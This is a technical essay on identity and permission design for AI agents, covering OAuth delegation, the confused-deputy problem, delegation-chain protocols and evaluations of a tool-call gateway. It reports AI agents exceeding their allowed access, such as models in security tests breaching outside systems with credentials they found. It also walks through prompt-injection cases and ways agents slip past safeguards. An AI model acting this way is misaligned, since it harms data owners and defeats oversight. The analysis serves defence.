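An agent can present a credential that identifies the user, the agent or both. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines two of these cases. In impersonation, the credential identifies only the user, so the service can't distinguish the agent from the user. In delegation, the credential identifies both, and the service can see that the agent is acting for the user. An agent that acts only for itself uses a credential that identifies only the agent, which is neither impersonation nor delegation.

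| | Impersonation | Own identity | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity the database receives | Tom | `hr-agent` | Tom, with `hr-agent` acting for him |
| Name in the database's log | Tom | `hr-agent` | Both, if the database records them |
| Permissions that apply | Tom's, or the part of them that the token covers | The agent's | Depends on the database's rule, but ideally only those that both have |

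Impersonation can still respect least privilege, because a token that identifies Tom may cover a single operation or last only a minute. But as with a borrowed login, the agent's mistakes appear in the log as Tom's. South therefore recommends replacing impersonation with delegation.

Claude Tag in effect impersonates the user in direct messages and uses its own identity in channels. Anthropic says that if a user requests a code change in a direct message, GitHub lists the user, not Claude's app, as the author of the pull request.

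### The confused deputy

An agent that uses only its own identity can give people access they don't have themselves. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), described an early case from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The program involved was a compiler, which translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run:

1. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file called `STAT`, in a directory called `SYSX`. To make this possible, the staff let it write to any file in that directory.
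2. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called `BILL`.
3. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named `BILL`.
4. The operating system saw that the compiler could write there and allowed the request. The compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own installation, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A user would then have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to `BILL` couldn't provide one for that file.

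Suppose Priya asks `hr-agent` what the northern sales manager earns. The agent queries the payroll table under its own account, and the database returns the figure because `hr-agent` has permission to read it. Nobody has stolen a credential or injected an instruction, and the trust policy and permission policy both worked as written. The dedicated service account made this possible because the database checked the agent's permissions without receiving Priya's identity.

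*Claude Tag*, a blog post by the security vendor Oasis Security, points out that this kind of access can also outlast its purpose in Claude Tag's channels. A marketer who joins a channel for a product launch can still query the company's data warehouse through Claude after the launch, although she has no access to it herself.

### Requiring both permissions

The usual repair is to allow a request only if both the user and the agent have permission for it. If P(u) is the user's set of permissions, P(a) is the agent's, and D is what the user has delegated for this task, then:

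allowed = P(u) ∩ P(a) ∩ D

Priya's question now fails because payroll isn't in P(u). Tom can still get salaries through the agent. He can't use it to delete payroll rows, even if he is allowed to delete them himself, because the agent's account can only read. He can use D to restrict the agent further, for instance to one department.

Either the database or a tool server in front of it can make this check. Podala Narasimha recommends the intersection for tool servers. The AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires a service to consider both identities in a delegated request, along with the token's other claims, but lets each service set its own rule for combining them.

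A program can't need both its own permission and the user's for every request it makes. Ordinary users couldn't write to Hardy's `STAT` file, so a compiler that always needed both permissions couldn't have recorded its statistics there. Likewise, `hr-agent` may need to write to an activity log that Priya can't change. An agent should need both permissions for requests it makes for a user, but only its own for housekeeping.

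A hijacked agent can exploit this distinction. If `hr-agent` may read payroll under its own identity, it can omit Priya's name and describe the query as routine maintenance. The database must therefore refuse payroll queries from `hr-agent` unless they include a token naming a user.

Limiting the agent to permissions it shares with the user also doesn't stop most prompt injections. Suppose Tom asks the agent to summarise a job application, and the application contains an instruction to copy the payroll table into the reply to the applicant. Tom and the agent are both allowed to read the payroll table, so the query passes. The applicant isn't allowed to read it, but the check doesn't catch this because no token identifies the applicant.

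Podala Narasimha suggests using Kubernetes impersonation headers, which let an agent make a request in a user's name. Kubernetes logs both identities but checks the user's permissions when deciding whether to allow the action. The agent's permissions determine only whom it may impersonate, so an agent working for an administrator could do whatever the administrator can.

The headers may also let an agent bypass another safeguard in the same framework. One of the framework's sample rules stops agents, which are identified by their service-account names, from deleting programs or scaling them to zero. Kubernetes applies such rules to the impersonated user, so this rule probably wouldn't block a request that an agent made while impersonating an administrator.

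### Several users, or none

The formula assumes exactly one user. If Tom and Priya are both in a channel with `hr-agent`, the company has to choose whose permissions to use:

| Permissions checked, besides the agent's | If Priya asks for salaries | If Tom asks for salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | She gets them | He gets them, and Priya can read the reply |
| Those of whoever asked | The database refuses | He gets them, and Priya can read the reply |
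| Those of everyone in the channel | The database refuses | The database refuses |

If the agent checks only the permissions of the person who asked, it will refuse Priya's question, but she can still read its answer to Tom's. The agent could send sensitive answers to Tom privately, but it would also have to keep them out of its context when it later replied in the channel. Otherwise, Priya could ask it to repeat them.

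In a group conversation, an agent can have difficulty identifying who made a request. If Priya writes "add salaries to the table" and Tom replies "looks good, go ahead", the agent might run her request with his permissions. Requiring every member to have permission avoids this problem, but the agent quickly becomes less useful as the group grows. If each of ten members independently has a 90% chance of being allowed to open a given document, there is only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten are allowed to open it.

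Claude Tag follows the first row. Anthropic defends this design on the grounds that a channel contains nobody's personal credentials, so it can't become a route into someone's private documents. Its documentation also says that Claude's access is predictable because it never depends on who asks. Both points are true. The design protects members' private accounts, but it doesn't stop a member from using Claude to reach company data that they couldn't open themselves.

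Curity objects that Claude Tag separates the user's identity from the agent's. A service contacted from a channel never receives both, so it can't apply rules based on who asked. The additional check Anthropic announced in June would move Claude Tag to the second row of the table and answer much of the objection. A service's own log would still lack the user's name unless Anthropic also passed it on.

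When the reporting agent runs on Friday, there is no user, so a strict intersection would leave it with no permissions. Skipping the user check whenever the name is missing would let `hr-agent` avoid the check too. It's safer to state explicitly that the reporting agent may use its own authority for its one bucket and one table, and that `hr-agent` may never read payroll without a named user. OAuth's client credentials grant covers the reporting agent's case by letting a program authenticate as itself and receive its own access token.

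Some scheduled jobs belong to a user. If Priya asks `hr-agent` to send her a salary report every Monday, running the job under the agent's own authority would recreate the confused deputy problem, because the report could include data she isn't allowed to see. The job should keep her identity and check her current permissions each time it runs. For work in a user's absence, the token exchange standard allows the authorization server to issue a refresh token, a credential that can obtain new access tokens later. The company must protect this additional secret and revoke it when Priya changes jobs.

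The authorization server can also ask an absent user to approve a sensitive step, for instance through a notification on their phone. Kasselman and colleagues suggest a protocol called CIBA for this. They say the approval has to result in a grant from the authorization server, and that clicking "approve" in the agent's own window isn't enough. They acknowledge that CIBA doesn't fit well when the need for approval arises halfway through a task.

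### Token exchange with both identities

To act for Tom under delegation, `hr-agent` needs a token that names both of them. Its code sends Tom's token and its own to the company's authorization server. Leaving out two fields that describe the token formats, the request contains:

```text
grant_type     urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token  (Tom's token)
actor_token    (the agent's token)
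audience       payroll-db
scope          payroll.read
```

The server validates both tokens and applies the company's policy. If it approves the request, it can issue a token with these claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "sub": "tom@example.com",
  "aud": "payroll-db",
  "exp": 1800000300,
  "scope": "payroll.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "hr-agent"
  }
}
```

The `sub` claim identifies the user whose authority the agent is using, and `act` identifies the agent. The database can look up the permissions of both and allow only those they share. The standard doesn't enforce this limit, so a database that ignores `act` would give the agent all of the user's permissions within the token's scope.

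If the agent's code leaves out `actor_token`, the same exchange can only produce impersonation. Even when the server receives both tokens, it may issue a token without `act`. A team that wants delegation should decode a token from its own server and check that both names are there.

Tom's original token can contain a `may_act` claim, which names a party that is allowed to act for him:

```json
"may_act": { "sub": "hr-agent" }
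```

If another agent obtains Tom's token and tries to exchange it, the server can refuse because the names don't match. This works only if the server also authenticates whoever makes the request. Jones and colleagues warn that without this authentication, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for other tokens.

The standard treats a single request for several services as a request for every listed scope at every listed service, which can be more access than the requester intended. If the reporting agent needed to read one store and write to another, a combined request would cover reading and writing at both. Two separate requests would avoid this.

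The new token also isn't closely tied to the old ones. If Tom signs out or an administrator revokes his original token, the agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built its own way to pass on the revocation.

The agent's name may not be in the claim that a service checks. AIMS puts it in `client_id`, the claim for the program that requested the token, whereas token exchange uses `act`. McGuinness (2026) says in the IETF draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards have no consistent way to represent who is acting for whom across different kinds of token. A database that checks only `act` could treat a delegated AIMS token as one that Tom is using himself.

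### Inside one service and across companies

A request often passes through several programs inside a service. If Tom asks an agent to approve a £40 expense claim, the expenses service might use one program to check the budget and another to make the payment. If each program forwarded Tom's access token to the next, an attacker who found that token in a log could use it to approve a £4,000 claim.

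Transaction tokens are meant to prevent this. The first program exchanges the access token for a token that is tied to this transaction and contains details such as the amount, the caller's network address and a unique transaction number. According to Kasselman and colleagues, nobody can use the new token as an access token, for another transaction, or for the same transaction with a changed amount. The programs behind the service still have to compare the amount in the token with the amount they are about to pay.

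An agent that needs data from another company faces a different difficulty, because that company has its own authorization server and won't accept tokens from Tom's employer directly. AIMS recommends a standard in development called OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining, which works in two steps:

1. The agent's code sends its current token to the employer's authorization server and receives a signed grant for the other company's server.
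2. It presents the grant to that server and receives an access token for the other company's database.

The other company has to trust the employer's server in advance, and it decides what Tom may do there. A related method suits an employer that subscribes to many online services and uses one identity provider for all of them. This method uses the record of Tom's original sign-in, so he doesn't have to sign in to each service again.

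### When agents pass work to other agents

Suppose Priya asks a planning agent why sales fell in the north. The planner passes the data work to an analyst agent, which starts a helper to read the files. At each hop, the authority passed on should be no greater than the authority received:

A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃

The symbol ⊇ means "contains everything in". With three invented scopes, a correct chain might be:

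| Hop | From | To | Authority passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Priya | `planner` | `sales.read`, `returns.read`, `summary.write` |
| 2 | `planner` | `analyst` | `sales.read`, `returns.read` |
| 3 | `analyst` | `file-helper` | `sales.read` |

If malicious instructions in a sales file hijack the helper, the helper can't use this authority to write to the summary table or read the returns. South lists recursive delegation among the unsolved problems for agents because it lacks a clear mechanism for narrowing authority like this.

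Token exchange can record who took part by placing one `act` claim inside another. The helper's final token would include:

```json
{
  "sub": "priya@example.com",
  "aud": "sales-exports",
  "scope": "sales.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "file-helper",
    "act": {
      "sub": "analyst",
      "act": {
        "sub": "planner"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the agent that is calling now, and the innermost identifies the first agent in the chain. The signature proves that the authorization server issued this statement, but not that the planner or the analyst agreed to anything, or that authority was reduced with each delegation.

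Suppose Priya had given the planner only `returns.read`, and the server mistakenly added `sales.read` at the second hop. The final token would be identical. The storage service couldn't detect the mistake, because the token contains only the last scope.

The standard also requires a service to ignore earlier agents when it decides whether to allow a request. The storage service can refuse a request because it distrusts `file-helper`, but not because it distrusts an agent that handled the request two hops earlier. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) say the standard lacks common rules for extending and validating a chain. They propose six OAuth profiles, which differ partly in how much of the chain a token discloses.

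### Do chains need a new protocol?

AIMS combines existing standards and drafts. The authorization server can compare each requested scope with the scope in the incoming token and refuse to widen it. AIMS also requires tamper-evident logs that record the agent, the user it acts for, the resource, the decision and a number that links related requests. Operators should be able to reconstruct the whole chain from these records. They could then see that authority had grown at the second hop, but perhaps only after the helper had read the files.

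Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposes putting more of this record into the token. OIDC-A adds new claims to OpenID Connect, including an optional `delegation_chain`. Without its issuers and times, the record for Priya's request would be:

```json
"delegation_chain": [
  {"sub": "priya", "aud": "planner",
   "scope": "sales.read returns.read summary.write"},
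  {"sub": "planner", "aud": "analyst",
   "scope": "sales.read returns.read"},
  {"sub": "analyst", "aud": "file-helper",
   "scope": "sales.read"}
]
```

A service that receives the token must check that the recipient of each step is the delegator of the next, that the steps are in time order, and that no step widens the scope. It would therefore catch the mistaken `sales.read` if the server recorded the steps accurately. The agents don't have to sign their own steps, so a compromised server could invent a consistent history. The paper includes no measurements or tests of an implementation.

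The service also has to know which scopes include others. Suppose the analyst limits the helper to `week-02.read`, which is part of the analyst's own scope, `sales.read`. A program that only compared names would not find `week-02.read` in the analyst's list and would refuse the request.

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, introduces a new kind of token for the Agent Identity Protocol. The system that starts the task signs the first block, which sets the permissions, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. Each agent that passes on work adds and signs a block that narrows the permissions and gives a reason. A service checks all the blocks and refuses the token if any block widens the permissions. An agent can therefore create a helper with fewer permissions without contacting an authorization server.

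Prakash overstates the gap that AIP has to fill. Nested `act` claims can record the original chain in a token exchange, but he writes that token exchange leaves no record of it. He also criticises AIMS for an unfinished authorization section, but he cites the first version, and the July version covers authorization at length. His stronger point is that the holder of an ordinary signed token can't narrow it, because any change would invalidate the signature.

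He tested implementations of AIP in two programming languages, Rust and Python:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Checking a token with no further delegation | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
| Checking a token with five delegations | 0.745 ms in Rust, 0.447 ms in Python |
| Size of a token with five delegations | About 2.2–2.4 kilobytes |
| Time added to an MCP tool call | 0.18–0.22 ms, compared with 0.30 ms for the whole call without AIP |
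| Time added to a task with two agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 ms out of 2,749 ms, or 0.086% |
| Simulated attacks refused | 600 out of 600 |

The timings make it unlikely that checking AIP tokens would noticeably slow an agent down. They come from one computer, so they don't include delays between data centres, and Prakash ran the two-agent task only ten times. They also don't show that AIP is faster than OAuth, because he compared it only with no authentication and with plain signed tokens. He lists a comparison with a real OAuth system as future work.

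The attack results are less informative. Prakash tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, and plain signed tokens stopped four. The other two were exceeding the maximum number of delegations and leaving the reason blank. AIP forbids both, but plain tokens have no such rules, so they were bound to fail. The test shows that the software enforces AIP's rules, but provides little evidence about whether real attackers could get around them.

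Shrinking authority at every hop doesn't limit the total either. If the planner's token has a budget of 50 cents, it can give ten helpers tokens for 50 cents each, and together they could spend $5. Prakash leaves it to other software to track the total. The first version of AIP also has no working revocation, so a hijacked planner could keep creating helpers until its own token expired.

A delegated token, whatever its format, can't restrict an agent that can use another credential instead. Suppose the analyst also has a service account that can read every file in `sales-exports`. Even if Priya delegates only `returns.read`, a hijacked analyst could still open the sales files under its own account. The storage service has to require delegated authority for this kind of work, just as the payroll database had to require a user's name.

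AIMS seems sufficient for a company whose agents all use one authorization server. The company already has to trust that server, which can enforce the narrowing rule every time it issues a token, although the company has to configure and test this itself. The case for AIP is stronger when a chain crosses several companies that don't share a server, or when agents create helpers too often to request a token each time. But those companies would all have to adopt AIP first, and many services still lack much simpler protections. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers that found no authentication on any of them.

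## How far separate identities limit harm

The reporting agent now has its own account, an exact trust policy, short-lived credentials and a permission policy with two statements. Its owners might argue that even if it misbehaves, it can only do harm that they can live with. Their argument has four premises:

1. Every route to a valuable resource checks the caller's identity.
2. The agent can obtain no identity but its own.
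3. That identity's permissions are close to what the task needs.
4. The harm possible within those permissions is tolerable.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows, because any harmful act has to pass an identity check, the agent can pass it only as itself, and its own permissions allow only tolerable harm. The argument would work without the premise about the task's needs, but that premise makes the last one believable, since an owner can think through the worst use of two permissions but not of two hundred.

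If any of the other three premises is false, the argument fails, but separate identities may still reduce harm. An agent that finds a stray database password gains access to one database, which is bad but much better than starting with access to every database in the account.

### Services that don't check who is calling

A permission policy restricts only requests to services that consult it. Suppose the finance team runs a dashboard in the same cluster as the reporting agent, and the dashboard shows payroll totals to anyone who opens its address. Kubernetes by default lets any pod connect to any other, so the agent can read those totals without a credential. The cloud's log would show only the dashboard's account making its usual reads of the payroll files.

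Teams often rely on the network, rather than logins, to keep strangers out of internal tools. This doesn't work when an agent inside the network reads text from outsiders, because a malicious file can direct the agent to use those tools.

A software flaw can have the same effect by letting a caller skip a check. The agent's own software can also provide a way around the check. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested two ready-made agent programs with a gateway that checks each tool call. When the programs' built-in tools for running commands, opening files and browsing the web were left on, the model used them and never contacted the gateway.

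Open network access extends the problem to other people's systems. The company's policies don't cover another company's servers, so whether the agent can get into them depends on how well their owners check identity. The agent can also use an open network to send out the files it is allowed to read.

Identity checks can hold up against a persistent attacker. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes an attacker's agent that spent two weeks trying to get cloud credentials from Perplexity, an AI company. AWS's logs recorded 3,681 failed file lookups over 14 hours. By its own account, Perplexity blocked every attempt by filtering web addresses and checking authorization.

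### Credentials that somebody left behind

The assumption that an agent can't obtain another identity is probably false at many companies. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case observed by NordLayer, a security vendor. A project's instructions directed a coding assistant to a configuration file for one access token, but the file also contained production passwords and a token for an internal personnel system. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time sent the contents to an outside AI service. Nobody had attacked the assistant, and it apparently wasn't looking for more access, but it obtained credentials for several identities besides its own.

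Staff can also give an agent a second identity on purpose. In another case from NordLayer, a company's MCP connection appeared to keep an assistant out of the company's internal documentation. An employee asked whether an API token would work instead, and it did.

Public code contains many more credentials. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to a commentary in SC Media. In 2026, it emerged that models from three AI companies had entered outside organisations' systems during security tests:

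- OpenAI's agents reached parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and credentials that they found exposed online played a part.
- Claude models reached production systems at three organisations, and credentials that they found or took played a part in at least two of the cases, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).
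- Google's Gemini reached systems at three companies, and SC Media reports that working credentials from public code played a part in two of the cases.

The tests measured how well models could attack computer systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off some of their usual safeguards. Anthropic's three cases came from six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in such tests could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. The incidents are therefore little evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would use somebody else's credential, but they show that a capable agent can find and use one it wasn't given.

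Giving every test agent its own account wouldn't have dealt with the exposed credentials, because they belonged to other people. A company can remove secrets from its own files, but it can't revoke other people's keys, so for those it can only restrict which addresses its agents can reach.

The OpenAI case also shows that two of the premises can fail together. Many of OpenAI's research workloads had shared one credential, which the company removed from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. The intrusion at Hugging Face still happened between 11 and 13 July, because the agents also exploited software flaws.

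Nicolas Blank, a consultant quoted by IT-Online, says the incident was as much a failure of identity and access as a technical one, because access controls determined where the agents could go. This seems half right, since the exposed credentials were an identity failure, but narrower permissions don't help where a flaw lets the caller skip the permission check. OpenAI still considers least privilege and strong authentication vital, but warns that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust".

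Narrow permissions can limit the damage after an agent has obtained someone else's identity. The agent that failed at Perplexity found a working customer credential at another company, in deleted code that remained in the project's history. It took control of the customer's workspace and obtained short-lived AWS credentials. These lacked permission to use the AI models the attacker wanted, according to Help Net Security. Their short lifetime presumably made no difference, because the agent could try them immediately. The missing permission stopped it from using the models, but it already controlled the workspace.

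### Permissions wider than the task

The best-known figures on agents' excess permissions come from 1Password, which sells password managers and other access tools. It surveyed 1,000 employees of US companies with at least 250 staff between 26 May and 3 June. Half worked in IT or security and half in development or engineering. Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, published the results in July:

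| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Agents at the company access data that nobody approved for them | 41% of respondents |
| Gives agents access that continues after the task | 40% of developers |
| Writes credentials directly into code or configuration files | 24% of developers |
| Company has had a security incident or breach from software accounts with too many permissions | 27% of respondents, and 33% of developers who use agents |

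One executive described an agent whose broad permissions let it take data from the wrong system. This made the company's reports inaccurate, and staff needed some time to find out why. With narrower permissions, the agent would probably have received an error message instead.

Atwell also writes that agents access roughly twice as much as companies have approved. The chart behind this claim compares the types of data agents are allowed to use with the types they can reach in practice. It doesn't measure how much data they read.

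1Password has a commercial interest in these results. It is building a product that issues credentials to agents and records who authorised them, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*. The answers also depend on what respondents knew about their companies, and 71% of respondents said they lacked a full view of which agents use credentials. The incident question covered all software accounts, not only those of agents, and the published results don't show how serious the incidents were.

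The survey is reasonable evidence that excess permissions are common. It doesn't show how much separate identities would help, because the published results don't compare companies that use them with companies that don't.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* estimates how much of an agent's access companies could remove. It uses an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, each weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. An agent with all 15 would score 31 points. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions cut this score by 27.9%, to about 22. Adding a classifier that predicted which permissions each task needed brought the total reduction from 31 points to 84.4%, leaving a score of about 5.

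An agent with its own account but all of its department's permissions roughly corresponds to the 27.9% result. The classifier that achieved the larger reduction also withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, though the author had decided beforehand that a practical system should do this in fewer than 10%. The score counts wrongly withheld permissions as exposure removed, and it measures what an agent could do rather than actual harm.

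Permissions can also become too wide during a task. *CreepScope* (2026) describes a model that used a permission left over from an earlier step to carry out an injected action. When the permission ended with that step, the system refused the action and the agent recovered. This result comes from one local test of one model.

Even a short policy may grant more access than it appears to if it lets the agent act as another identity, as in the closure calculation in "Choosing the permissions of an agent's role".

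### Harm within the permissions

The reporting agent needs one sales file each Friday but has permission to read the whole bucket, which would contain 156 files if it held three years of weekly sales. A hostile instruction could make the agent send them all to an outside address. If the network blocks that, the agent could still copy their contents into `weekly_summary`, where everyone with access to the table could see them.

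The agent's permissions also allow the doubled figure for the north. If the purchasing team uses the table to order stock, it might buy twice as much as it needs.

Whether this harm is tolerable depends on the data and on how people use the table. A small shop might lose little if a competitor saw its weekly sales. A leak of unpublished sales figures could be serious for a publicly traded company, even though the agent's identity and permissions would be the same.

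The owners also cannot rely on a more capable model to resist attacks. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, more capable models tended to be easier to manipulate, and attacks on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded more than 90% of the time when the agent decided step by step. The experiment covered only four models, so the trend is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to expect more capable models to solve the problem.

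Defenders of the practice have four replies, all of which add something to identity:

| | Leaked sales files | False figures | Overwritten rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network limits | Block transfers to unapproved addresses | No effect | No effect |
| Checks on each call's arguments | Can restrict reading to this week's file | Catch only implausible figures | Can refuse to replace a row |
| Approval by a person | Can stop a transfer outside the company | May catch an error before anyone uses the figures | Can stop the change |
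| Backups | No effect | Restore the old figures once somebody notices | Restore the rows once somebody notices |

Network limits are the easiest of these to set for the reporting agent, which needs to reach only the cloud's services and the model provider. Checks on arguments take more work because somebody has to write the rules. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a program request permission for a specific operation when an ordinary scope would be too broad.

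People who have to approve every step soon stop reading the requests, so approval works best when reserved for irreversible actions, such as payments or messages to customers. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which a user approves a set of planned actions together. These reduce the number of prompts, but they help only if software then enforces the plan.

A backup must be stored where the agent's role can't change it. Backups restore only data, so if the purchasing team has already ordered too much stock, restoring the table won't cancel the order.

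Having ordinary code add up the sales, with the model writing only the commentary, protects better against plausible false figures. An instruction hidden in a file then couldn't change the totals, but anyone who can edit the file's sales numbers still could.

### The aiAuthZ experiment

Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, combines checks on arguments with proof of which user is asking. It runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, so a hijacked agent can't rewrite the rules. A request goes through these steps:

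1. The user's software signs each message with that user's secret key.
2. The gateway verifies the signature and records the sender as the session's current user.
3. When the model requests a tool, the agent's software first sends the call to the gateway.
4. The gateway checks whether the user's role may use that tool, whether the file paths, web addresses or recipients are allowed, and whether there have been too many calls.

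A message may claim that the owner has approved something, but the gateway goes by the signature.

For the main test, Kodathala adapted eight attack scenarios from *Agents of Chaos*. That study had 20 researchers spend two weeks probing agents with access to email, chat and files. The attacks included instructions from people who didn't own the agent and text planted in documents. He ran 15 models through each scenario five times, with different amounts of randomness. If a model requested the dangerous action in any of the five runs, he counted the scenario as an attempted attack.

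He also ran two models on the banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, with 20 task-attack pairs in each condition. In these tests, the gateway allowed payments only to known recipients.

| Measure | Without the gateway | With the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted scenarios in which a dangerous call got through | 0–62%, depending on the model, and 75% for one model tested on only four scenarios | 0% |
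| Successful attacks on AgentDojo | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed with no attack present | 100% | 80% |

The zero in the first row was certain in advance because the policy reserved the dangerous tools for the owner, and every test caller was somebody else. Kodathala acknowledges this, calling it "immediate" that such a policy blocks a tool it forbids. He argues that the useful result is that every model got the same protection. Without the gateway, only Fable 5 refused all eight attacks, and the most expensive model refused half of them.

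The AgentDojo test left the gateway almost nothing to improve, because neither model completed an attack even without a defence. With the gateway in place, the two models made seven calls that served the attacker, and the gateway blocked all of them. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, which accounts for the drop to 80%. Kodathala points out that any other system with the same list of recipients would have blocked the same calls.

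His comparison of the gateway's components on nine scenarios is more informative. The full design stopped all nine attacks, argument rules without verified users stopped four, and delegation tokens alone stopped none. In the five attacks that the argument rules missed, someone posed as the owner to use a tool the owner was allowed to use. Kodathala rebuilt the simpler designs himself, and delegation tokens are meant to work alongside a policy, so the result isn't a fair ranking of products. But it suggests that verified identity and rules about actions each stop attacks that the other misses.

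The gateway can't stop an injection that uses the current user's authority and stays within the permitted arguments, or a series of permitted calls that are harmful only in combination. The paper is a preprint by one author testing his own system. The gateway verifies the human user, not the agent's service account, so the paper doesn't test whether giving each agent a separate account reduces harm.

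### What federation and short lifetimes contribute

Federation and short credential lifetimes help mainly by making it harder for an agent to obtain any identity but its own. Federation leaves fewer permanent keys in files for an agent to find, and short lifetimes mean that most of the old credentials it does find have expired.

This benefit depends on how the rest of the company stores its credentials. If the reporting agent switches to federation but four other scripts keep their storage key in a shared folder, the agent may still find that key. Moving those scripts to federation would limit the agent more than any further change to its own tokens.

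| Trouble | What federation adds | What short lifetimes add | What limits the remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Fewer stored keys for the attacker's instructions to exploit | Old credentials that the agent finds no longer work | Permissions, network limits and checks on each call |
| Overstepping | Fewer stored keys to try after a refusal | Old credentials that the agent finds no longer work | Permissions, approval and backups |
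| Theft | No permanent key to copy from the agent | A stolen copy soon stops working | Permissions, and how quickly the team cuts off the thief |

Federation and short token lifetimes do not put a login on the payroll dashboard, narrow the agent's role or make a false sales figure less harmful. The November key-vault case suggests that a team whose tokens already last only an hour would probably gain more from removing stray credentials than from shortening the lifetime further.

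### The search for direct evidence

No field study seems to have measured how much harm separate identities, federation or short-lived credentials prevent. The 1Password survey counts incidents but has no comparison group, and the study of the invented company counts permissions rather than harm.

The closest evidence is Hagverdiyev's comparison of broad and task-limited tokens. The broad token was signed, named its subject, audience and task, and had an expiry time, but it didn't restrict actions or resources. The service still carried out forbidden actions under it, despite the verified identity and expiry time, and only the added limits on permissions stopped them.

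Adding proof of possession to the limited token brought no further measurable reduction, because the number of forbidden actions was already zero.

Hagverdiyev also gave each model one more decision after a refusal. The models continued safely in 54–100% of cases, depending on the model, and no second decision led to a forbidden action. This is mildly reassuring if the worry is that a refused agent might look for another way to do harm, but each model had only one more attempt. The experiment also counted forbidden actions but did not measure losses.

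A few hundred companies could be enough for a field study. Suppose 30% of companies with shared agent accounts have an incident in a year, and separate identities halve that rate. With about 120 companies in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Companies that give each agent its own identity would be hard to compare fairly with companies that don't. They probably also fix software flaws faster and keep better logs, so they might have fewer incidents anyway. Better logs could also make them report more incidents, because they would notice attacks that other companies miss. Researchers could reduce both problems by randomly choosing which agents within one company get separate identities first and monitoring all of them the same way.

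## Testing that the controls hold

The reporting agent's owners can test their own controls without waiting for such a study. They need to know whether the configuration is what they intended, whether the running system enforces it, and whether anyone would notice a breach. No single kind of test can answer all three questions. At GDS, the configuration file contained a subject check that AWS never received. A correct policy achieves little if the agent's software still uses an old key, and a company with the right policy and the right credentials may still keep no record of who read its files.

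### Searching a policy for unwanted access

If a developer types `sales-exports*` instead of `sales-exports/*` in the role's permission policy, the policy also covers every other bucket whose name begins with `sales-exports`. The team won't catch this by trying to read the payroll, personnel and finance buckets, because AWS will still refuse each time. They also can't try to read a file from a bucket that doesn't exist yet, such as a `sales-exports-archive` that somebody may create next year.

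Automated reasoning can find this mistake. In 2018, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, described Zelkova, an AWS tool that turns a policy into a logical formula. A solver then searches for values that make the formula true. If a is the requested action and r the resource, the reporting agent's correct policy becomes:

P(a, r) = (a = GetObject ∧ r matches `sales-exports/*`) ∨ (a = PutItem ∧ r = `weekly_summary`)

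The symbol ∨ means "or". If a policy also denies some requests, Zelkova adds the requirement that no denial applies. The team writes a second policy, L, for the most access it would accept, and the solver looks for a request that satisfies:

P(a, r) ∧ ¬L(a, r)

Here ¬ means "not", so this is a request that the policy allows and the limit forbids. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the policy stays within the limit for every possible action and file name. With the mistyped pattern, `sales-exports-archive/january.csv` is such a request, so the check fails. The 2018 version showed users only whether the check passed, not the offending request.

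A policy that allows nothing would pass this check, so the team should also test that the policy allows the two things the agent needs.

Some faults are hard to find with sample requests because they depend on a missing field. Backes and colleagues describe a message queue that should accept messages from only one source. Its policy puts that condition under `ForAllValues`, which in effect means "if the request includes a source, it must be this one". AWS accepts the right source and refuses a wrong one, so the two obvious tests pass. But a request with no source also satisfies the condition, so anyone can send messages. Zelkova's formula includes this case, and the tool correctly marks the queue as open to the world.

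In theory, wildcards can make policy questions too slow to solve in practice, but Zelkova answered 99% of a sample of one million within 160 milliseconds each. It returns "unknown" if the solver runs out of time or the policy contains something it can't handle, and a team should treat an "unknown" result as a failed check.

### When several policies apply

Suppose the sales team keeps `sales-exports` in its own AWS account. The bucket's policy can then trust the reporting agent's whole account and let that account's administrator decide which roles get access. Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, work through a similar case:

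| Whom the bucket's policy trusts | What the role's policy allows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's account | Nothing | AWS refuses the read |
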